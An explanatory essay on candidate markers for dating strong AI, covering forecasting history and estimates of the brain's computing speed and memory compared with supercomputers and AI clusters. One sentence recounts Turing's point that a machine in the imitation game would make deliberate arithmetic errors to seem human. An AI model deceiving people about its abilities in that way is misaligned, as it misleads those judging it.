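# Proposed markers for the start of strong AI: computing power and memory, autonomous spoken language, and financial prediction

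## Strong AI and what a marker of its arrival must do

Strong AI here means a machine with general intellectual ability at or above the human level, now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Anyone who forecasts its arrival needs a rule for deciding when it has arrived, but an observer cannot measure general ability directly. Forecasters have therefore proposed markers, which are observable conditions that stand in for it. Some would date strong AI from the point at which computers reach a stated speed and memory. Others would date it from when a system can act on its own and hold a spoken conversation, and still others from when a system can predict the prices of many financial instruments.

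One of the earliest dated forecasts combined two of these conditions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and has to decide which is which. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

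Turing defined storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states a machine can be in, so his figure of 10^9 is in bits and equals about 125 megabytes. That was about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day, which had about 165,000 bits. He based the figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favored the low end, supposed that most of it held visual impressions, and would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind man. He thought speed was no obstacle, since machine parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster. The remaining task was programming, which he reckoned sixty people might finish in fifty years of steady work at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, for a total of about 10^9 digits. He presented the memory figure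 as something the machine would need, so a 10^9-bit computer would not by itself be a sign of intelligence.

Turing offered the 70 per cent figure as a forecast, not a pass mark. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so a machine that just met the forecast would still lose more rounds than it won. He replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when a machine plays as when the players are a man and a woman, which is a stricter standard than the forecast. He had the players type so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator, so speech is a later addition to the test. Language models have since met the 1950 condition in typed conversation.

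### Two senses of "strong AI"

In philosophy, "strong AI" usually has a different meaning. John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, distinguished weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He argued against strong AI with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand out in return for the ones that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, even though he does not understand them. Searle concluded that no program is sufficient for understanding, however good its output.

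The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the term differently. In Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), which carries his remarks from *Forbes*, strong AI is "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". This defines strong AI by ability and leaves open whether the machine is conscious. Usage has never settled. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) use "strong AI" for a conscious mind and "AGI" for human-level capability. They attribute the frequent confusion of the two to a common assumption that consciousness must come before or with general intelligence.

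From here on, "strong AI" is used in Kurzweil's sense. Searle's sense is set aside because a marker can tell us almost nothing about it. If flawless answers in Chinese leave his question open, so do a fast processor, a fluent phone call and a profitable trading record. Turing had already met a version of this difficulty. A Professor Jefferson had demanded a machine that writes a sonnet because of emotions it actually feels, and Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that by this standard the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew one testable expectation from Searle's argument, though it is too little to date the arrival of strong AI. Someone who accepts the argument should think a project based on modified human brains more likely to produce something that seems conscious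 than a project based on algorithms.

### What vague targets did to past forecasts

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, then at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know how reliable forecasts of human-level AI had been. They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date. To compare these 95, Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using either the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. If a forecast mentioned only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used its date unchanged, reasoning that the list contained roughly equal numbers of each.

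The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. They clustered somewhat, with 34 of the 95 predictions placing AI 16 to 25 years after they were written. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these gave a date within five years of its end. The data therefore did not support the popular jibe that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death.

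Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from non-experts, was a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016), Katja Grace traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, but the analysis treated it as showing who was an expert. Kurzweil and four others appeared on both sides of the comparison. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession, he found differences. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers.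 Outside those two groups and the futurists, half the predictions were more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse.

The clustering remains after the correction, though it may show less than it seems to. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, suggested that people with no idea when a technology will come tend to name a date 10 to 50 years away, because they see no path to anything sooner and would feel overconfident naming anything later. He also complained that forecasters rarely define what they are forecasting, so two of them may have radically different things in mind. This is a more serious problem for the 95 dates, because if one forecaster writes 2020 and another 2070, the years alone don't show whether they disagree about the pace of research or agree about it and mean different machines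 by "AI".

Two early forecasts about AI show the value of a definite target. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Anyone could check that forecast in 1967, and it was wrong. In 1958 he and Allen Newell wrote, in a passage that *The Logic Theorist and its children* reproduces, that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. That forecast has no deadline, so no one can show that it has failed. Even a careful forecast can become less precise when others restate it. Armstrong and Sotala describe Turing's prediction in one place as a 30 per cent pass rate and in another as an AI passing the test by 2000, which are different claims.

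One remedy is to spell the concept out in full. Muehlhauser offered a version in which a machine must match the median paid worker in 95 per cent of the occupations on the official US list, after no more than six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the human cost. This definition is exact, but checking it would take enormous effort. Muehlhauser saw that it would also be met late, because by the time a machine reached human level in the last required occupation, it would probably be far beyond human level in many of the others. Later composite definitions of AGI have the same problem. A single marker can be checked earlier and with little effort, but it is less closely tied to what it stands for.

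### Four demands on a marker

A marker that is to do this job has to satisfy four demands:

1. No machine should meet it while strong AI is absent. When one does, the marker has given a false alarm.
2. Once strong AI exists, some machine should meet it without long delay. Strong AI with the marker still unmet is a miss.
3. It should yield a date that outsiders can check, without relying on the word of the developer or on a private judgement about what counts.
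4. It should be hard to meet by narrow optimisation, that is, by building a system for the marker and for nothing else.

The first two can be put as probabilities. Write S for "strong AI exists" and M for "a machine has met the marker". Bayes' rule then gives

odds of S after seeing M = odds of S before × P(M | S) / P(M | not S).

In an invented example, an observer gives strong AI one chance in ten of existing, and a machine would meet the marker with 90 per cent probability if strong AI existed and 30 per cent if it did not. If the marker is met, the observer's probability that strong AI exists rises from 10 per cent to only 25 per cent. Removing every miss would lift that to 27 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 30 per cent to 1 per cent would lift it to 91 per cent. False alarms are therefore the greater problem when a met marker is taken as evidence that strong AI has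 begun. Misses matter more when people conclude from an unmet marker that strong AI is still some way off.

Chess is the standard example of both errors. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought that programs able to do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game: "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Ernest Davis later recalled the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, and added that, if his memory served, the guess had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. Anyone who had used Hofstadter's view as a marker would have announced strong AI in 1997, which would have been a false alarm. The same marker would miss a program that preferred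 poetry to chess, because such a program would be a fine candidate for strong AI but would never become world champion. Almost no human could become world champion either, which suggests that world-champion chess was a poor stand-in for human-level ability from the start.

The Kasparov match was almost ideal as a date for outsiders to check, since the games were public and the rules were old. Chess failed as a marker of strong AI because engineers could work on it directly. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter's later comment that Deep Blue plays very good chess, "so what?", because its play reveals nothing about how people play. Enthusiasts can fairly object that sceptics raise such reservations only after the machine has won. Stating the marker and its weaknesses beforehand is the best protection against that objection and against the temptation to add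 reservations afterwards.

The demands also conflict with each other. Turing noticed that his game is weighted against the machine, since a man pretending to be a computer would be given away by his slow arithmetic, and he granted that a machine might think in a way that looked nothing like human conversation. He called this objection "a very strong one" and accepted it, because a machine that did play well would settle the matter regardless. In effect, he tolerated misses to avoid false alarms. But the game also leaves room for narrow optimisation. Turing described how a machine programmed to play it would get sums wrong on purpose to hide its accuracy, which would make it seem more human without adding to its general ability.

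### Means, behaviour and results

The proposed markers differ in what they measure. Speed and memory describe the equipment that strong AI is supposed to need, and a machine can have them while it sits idle. Armstrong and Sotala found many forecasts of the type "Moore's law hence AI". Moore's law is the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and they accepted the inference from it to AI only where the forecaster had shown that no new insight was needed. Conversation and autonomy are behaviour, which somebody has to observe and judge. Market prediction is a result that can be checked against prices, whatever the machine is like inside, although the owner of a successful system may prefer not to publish it.

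A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, measured in FLOP. Running compute is the rate of operations a finished model needs while it works, measured in FLOP/s. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a trained model stores what it has learned, and their count largely determines how much memory the model takes up. A financial instrument is a tradable contract or claim, such as a share, a bond, a currency or an option.

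A hardware threshold is unclear unless its author says whether it is a total or a rate. Kurzweil used a rate, estimating that a functional equivalent of the whole brain would need about 10^16 calculations per second. He expected hardware that fast to cost $1,000 by around 2020.

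## The case for a processing-speed threshold

Kurzweil's 10^16 was one of several hardware targets based on the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out his own in 1997. They argued that the brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so the amount of computation it performs must be enough for general intelligence, provided that someone finds the right program. They added that AI had improved about as fast as the computers AI researchers could afford, which suggested that hardware was limiting its progress. Computer speed is also convenient for forecasters because, unlike scientific insight, they can measure it and extend its past growth into the future.

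Moravec and Bostrom both thought that a computer would need more than speed to become intelligent. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", which is a claim about timing. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) treated software as a separate problem, and in a 2008 postscript he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. A speed threshold therefore shows when strong AI becomes possible, but it marks the arrival of strong AI only if software follows hardware closely.

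### Hardware as the pace-setter

Moravec's evidence for a processing-speed threshold came largely from his own field, robot vision. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he matched tasks to computer speeds, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS it could follow complex gray patches, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs became good at reading printed text at about 10 MIPS, and at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

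He used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as prices fell, from supercomputers costing $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess fit this explanation, since computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines throughout and chess programs had kept improving. Bostrom concluded that AI's failures in the 1970s and 1980s were no argument against its future, because the computers of the time were about as powerful as an insect's nervous system.

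Many of Moravec's colleagues disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, believed computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) found a weakness in Moravec's choice of examples. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, he pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computer speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew. Progress that tracks speed in the avoided fields is therefore weak evidence about the chosen ones. Moravec replied that those researchers had tried to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, while most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous speed and knowledge. Hanson then asked whether researchers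 would also gather that knowledge at a rate that kept pace with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but he maintained that "under current circumstances" computing power determined the rate of progress. His evidence is good for perception and chess, but for the rest of intelligence he was relying on a judgement about conditions in 1998.

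### From the retina to the whole brain

To turn the brain into a number, Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye. Its output cables carry about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work therefore comes to

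10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's processing speed by that factor gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

The retina figure rests on programs that Moravec and others had written, so most of the doubt is about scaling it up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate changed with his method. In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in circuits and got 10^12. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14.

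Anders Sandberg, a researcher who contributed to the same commentary, objected to comparing volumes and preferred to count neurons. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, a ratio of only 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, when a smaller ratio would make it too large. He also raised a doubt that is harder to answer, that the cortex, a dense three-dimensional network, may do more computing in the same space than the retina, which is flat, highly optimised and repetitive. Moravec answered that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so volume is the better guide. He admitted that the retina might be more or less efficient than other tissue, which would make his figure too high or too low.

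Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match between them as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, so the check adds little support.

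### Counting neurons and synapses

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and obtained an upper bound by counting parts. He assumed 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17.

Bostrom rounded the result to 10^17. The rounding matters little compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, and Bostrom thought the true requirement might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together, making their signals redundant. The firing rate is the most doubtful input. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per neuron per second. Replacing Bostrom's rate of 100 with that range lowers his product to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15, which is much closer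 to Moravec's estimate.

Sandberg's own estimate in the 1998 commentary was 10^16 instructions per second, a mid-range figure equal to Kurzweil's. He grouped the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them, and assumed 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike.

These estimates are for doing the brain's work, and copying a brain in detail would take much more computing power. According to AI Impacts (2015), Sandberg and Bostrom later estimated that emulation, which means running a model of a brain's actual structure on a computer, would need 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s at the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. Bostrom based another estimate for detailed simulation on the Blue Brain project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a cortical column of 10,000 neurons on a machine performing 22.8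 × 10^12 FLOP/s. He scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That total implies only 10^10 neurons, and with the 10^11 he used in his earlier calculation it would be about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

The most thorough survey of the question is by Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods:

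- The mechanistic method asks how many FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Bostrom's product is a simple example.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method sets a ceiling by dividing the brain's energy budget by the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information.
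- The communication method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain.

Carlsmith relied mainly on the mechanistic method, and on that basis found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He gave the functional method less weight, partly because the retina may differ too much from the rest of the brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is required. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures.

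His question is the right one for a marker because he asked what processing speed would be sufficient. He did not assume that the brain performs anything like a FLOP, and a machine that works quite differently might need far less. But he did assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Real machines often fall short of this, so a computer rated at 10^15 FLOP/s does not necessarily meet his condition.

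### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts, the forecasting project where Katja Grace works, tried to avoid this problem by measuring communication directly, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard TEPS test, a computer builds a large network of points joined by lines, called edges, and then searches it. The score is the number of edges it follows each second. A brain can't run the test, but its neurons already form a network, so Grace counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge. She multiplied 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1–2 spikes per second and got 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

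Sequoia, the best computer on the test in 2015, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. By this measure, the brain was roughly one to thirty times as powerful as Sequoia. Grace estimated the cost of matching the brain at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour and expected it to fall to $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. She called the price trend behind this forecast a fairly wild guess.

AI Impacts also converted the result into arithmetic speed. In the few computers it compared, TEPS and FLOP/s rose roughly in proportion. If the same ratio holds for brains, which nobody has checked, the brain's speed is equivalent to about 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The measure is useful mainly because it tests a different bottleneck and still gives a result within the range of the arithmetic estimates.

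| Author | What the figure estimates | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Imitating the function of groups of about 1,000 neurons with efficient programs | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith | Performing tasks as well as the brain | 10^13 to 10^17, with 10^15 probably enough |
| Kurzweil | A functional equivalent of the whole brain | 10^16 |
| Sandberg | Handling the signals between cortical columns | 10^16 |
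| AI Impacts | Matching the brain's internal communication, converted to FLOP/s | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Bostrom | Simulating every neuron in simplified form | 2.5 × 10^17, written as 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, as given by AI Impacts | Copying a brain at three levels of detail | 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 |

Moravec counted instructions and Carlsmith counted floating-point operations, but this difference is minor compared with gaps of a thousandfold or more between estimates. Much of the spread in the table comes from estimating different things. The functional figures are the relevant ones for dating strong AI, because a machine can have general ability without copying anyone's brain. The emulation figures are better read as a generous upper limit on the computing power needed.

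### When machines passed the estimates

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or every 18 months. The waiting time for a target is then

doubling time × log2(target ÷ 1.5 × 10^12).

His lower bound of 10^14 is 6.1 doublings away, and 10^17 is 16.0 doublings away. The table compares the resulting dates with the years when a supercomputer first passed each speed on Linpack, the benchmark used for the TOP500 supercomputer ranking.

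| Target | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | First passed on Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | early 2004 | early 2007 | 2005 (Blue Gene/L) |
| 10^17 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2018 (Summit) |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | 2020 (Fugaku) |
| 10^18 | spring 2017 | end of 2026 | 2022 (Frontier) |

Bostrom published slightly different dates: 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for the upper. The upper-bound dates fit 2.5 × 10^17 rather than the 10^17 in his text, so he probably extrapolated from the unrounded product.

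Bostrom's hardware forecast was very good, as every crossing fell between his two dates. But growth slowed over the period. Speed doubled about every 13 months from the 1997 machine to Blue Gene/L, which Bostrom recorded at 2.6 × 10^14 in October 2005. It then doubled about every 19 months until LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026. Bostrom had warned in 1997 that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years.

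The crossing dates also depend on whether speed is measured as sustained or peak. Linpack measures the speed a machine sustains while solving a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits. This is lower than the theoretical peak. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports a sustained speed of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s and a peak of 2.736 × 10^18. When a machine is near a threshold, the difference can shift the date by years. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak of about 1.25 × 10^17 in 2016 but sustained only 9.3 × 10^16, so 10^17 was passed in 2016 by peak speed but not until 2018 by sustained speed.

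The gap is far wider on harder tests such as the HPCG benchmark, which makes a machine fetch scattered data from memory, as many scientific programs do. The best score in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) is LineShine's 2.2 × 10^16, one hundredth of its Linpack speed. By that standard, supercomputers have passed Kurzweil's 10^16 but have not reached Bostrom's 10^17.

Lower precision makes the dates earlier. AI programs work well with short, imprecise numbers, which chips can process much faster. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast with mixed-precision numbers, and that this gain is small because the machine has no specialised accelerator chips. TOP500 (2025) counted four machines above 10^18 operations per second at 64 bits. CHIE-4, a Japanese system outside that group, was then running at 3.3 × 10^18 in mixed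 precision.

The largest AI clusters are faster still. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the chips at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, together match 1.475 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. Epoch counts each chip at its maximum rated speed with 8-bit numbers, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second on ordinary matrices, so Colossus 2 can perform about 3 × 10^21 per second. That is more than a thousand times LineShine's Linpack speed, though the Colossus 2 figure is an 8-bit peak and LineShine's is a sustained 64-bit speed.

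By the same conversion, the largest AI site passed 10^21 in about March 2026, a level that Carlsmith thought very unlikely to be too low. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even so, the largest site on Epoch AI's list of future record-holders would stay below Sandberg and Bostrom's middle level of 10^22. That site is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

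These cluster figures are rougher than Linpack scores. Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and reports in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Counting a whole site as one computer is also generous because, as Epoch notes, a site need not be devoted to a single training run.

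### Whose computer counts

In the 1998 commentary, Hanson asked Moravec which researchers need fast computers. If progress depends on the speed of the median researcher's computer, he argued, then governments could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If it depends on the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that this maximum had also stayed the same from 1960 to 1990. Hanson doubted that it had, because he believed some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

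In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a parallel computer with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it because the processors spent so long exchanging data. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS. AI researchers had access to machines with much higher rated speeds during the stall, but in his experience they were of little practical use.

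Moravec estimated that giving the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites to the remaining 1 per cent would put the recipients about seven years ahead, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's own logic, concentrating resources would speed up progress even with that cut.

Moravec then built a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer costing $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and strong AI needs 10^8 MIPS. Their computers reach that speed in year 20. If only 125 researchers share the same hardware budget, each has eight times the power and they reach it in year 17. Ten researchers reach it in year 14. Moravec did not believe the last result, because he thought that building AI takes much trial and error and ten people could not do enough of it. Hanson noted that the model left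 out the relation between researchers, computing power and successful trials. If adding researchers had no drawback, he said, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Even Moravec did not think speed alone determined when AI would arrive. His estimate also depended heavily on an assumption about money. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of real ones were available, so AI would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. Bostrom, too, allowed up to ten years between the first sufficiently fast supercomputer and the first one available to AI researchers.

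By 2026 the priorities had reversed, and the largest machines were being built for AI. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the ranking's organisers as saying that growth has shifted to "AI factories", and that five American companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Ordinary university researchers have nothing comparable, but the hardware available to them has also passed Moravec's threshold. In 2020 Carlsmith listed a single Nvidia V100 processor at about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, fifteen years after Blue Gene/L reached that speed.

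## The case for a memory threshold

The V100 processor that matched Moravec's speed estimate had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Moravec thought the human brain held about three thousand times as much. By his estimates, a V100 counts as brain-sized hardware only if the threshold covers speed but not memory.

Memory is included because a machine can use only the knowledge it can hold or look up. A fast computer can save some memory by recomputing things when it needs them, but many facts can't be worked out from other facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year in which an institution began. Someone who knows only that it was between 1500 and 2025 still has about 500 years to choose from, and recording the right one takes about 9 bits, which extra speed can't supply.

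Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, also observed that throughout the history of computing, memory had kept pace with speed at about one byte for each instruction per second. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand of each, and the supercomputers of 1990 had a billion of each. At this ratio, a computer needs roughly one second to run once through its memory. The first Macintosh, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, took a quarter of a second to do this and seemed very fast, but it could run only small programs. The last model with that speed had four megabytes, took eight seconds and was "intolerably slow". Buyers kept the ratio steady by considering whether their next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory.

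### Counting synapses

Moravec placed most of the brain's memory in its synapses, and supposed that each had enough distinguishable states to store one byte. With 10^14 synapses, the brain would hold 10^14 bytes (100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes). At one megabyte per MIPS, this matched his speed estimate of 100 million MIPS, and he remarked that the ratio seemed to hold for nervous systems too. But one byte per synapse was a guess, so the match only weakly supports either number.

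Neuroscientists later found a way to measure the states. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block contained 449 synapses, most of them on spines, small knobs on the receiving neuron that are larger where the synapse is stronger. In a few places, the same sending fibre had made two synapses on the same branch of the receiving neuron. Both had been through the same history of signals, so any difference in size would show how imprecisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse.

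The pairs turned out to be nearly identical, with a typical variation of about 8 per cent, while spine volume across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time. Since log2(26) is 4.7, each synapse could store 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76 per cent gave 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. For the whole brain,

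10^14 synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 5.9 × 10^13 bytes, or 59 terabytes.

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same tissue by sorting the spines into non-overlapping size classes. They found 24 classes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse, which would give 51 to 57 terabytes. The agreement with the earlier analysis adds only limited support, because the new measure of precision came from only ten pairs of synapses in one small piece of a rat's brain, and the standard error on the 24 classes was 5.4.

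The number of synapses is a larger source of doubt. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* cites estimates from 10^13 to 10^15, which at 4.7 bits each gives 6 to 590 terabytes. Counting only the strengths of synapses may also leave out some of what the brain stores. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a brain able to grow new synapses can also store information in where it puts them.

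### Measuring what people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the size of human memory without relying on synapses. He used measured rates at which people take information into very long-term memory and lose it. He also worked out how much information people would need for the things they can do from memory. His estimates came out around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, the same storage that Turing thought his imitation game would need. Spread over the waking hours of a seventy-year life, 10^9 bits is about two thirds of a bit per second.

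The synapse count at 4.7 bits each is 470,000 times larger. Measurement error can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but the two methods measure different quantities. The synapse count gives the number of states the brain could be in, and an observer could tell which state it is in only by inspecting every synapse. A brain has to recover its memories through neurons firing, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity* distinguishes what a network can store and safely retrieve this way from what its synapses could hold.

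Noise is one reason the retrievable amount is smaller. Many signals arriving at a synapse fail to release any transmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse which responds to one spike in ten would have to average about 1,300 spikes to reach the precision they observed, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. A neuron that has to act within a second gets only a rough reading of the synapse's strength, so it can't use all 4.7 bits. Many synapses may also duplicate one another. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* makes this objection to synapse counts in general, since not all synapses need to contribute to memory.

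Landauer's figure also leaves things out. He titled his 1988 follow-up *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, a distinction that counts against using 10^9 bits as a hardware requirement. In 1986 he had already speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than the facts require. If he was right, a machine with 125 megabytes could store a lifetime of memories and still lack the spare capacity to use them as a person does.

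### Bostrom's reason for ignoring memory

Bostrom accepted that a computer would need a great deal of memory to replicate the brain's performance, but he thought speed would be harder to achieve. He considered one byte per synapse a reasonable estimate, which gives 5 × 10^14 bytes for the whole brain. At the traditional ratio of one byte of memory per operation per second, a computer that reached his target of 10^17 operations per second would have 200 times the memory it needed.

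Bostrom saw one exception, which was that the speed requirement would drop below the memory requirement if Moravec was right that efficient programs could do the brain's work with a thousandth of the operations. But Bostrom expected the same shortcuts to cut the memory requirement by at least a factor of ten, so he concluded that forecasters could concentrate on speed.

Both the speed target and the ratio now look doubtful. With Grace's much lower firing rates, the number of operations needed per second falls to between half and ten times the number of bytes, so memory no longer looks easier to supply than speed. AI chips also no longer follow the traditional ratio. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, or one byte for every 25,000 of the 8-bit operations it can perform in a second. About 730 of these chips are needed to hold 59 terabytes, and together they are more than a thousand times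 as fast as the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought probably enough.

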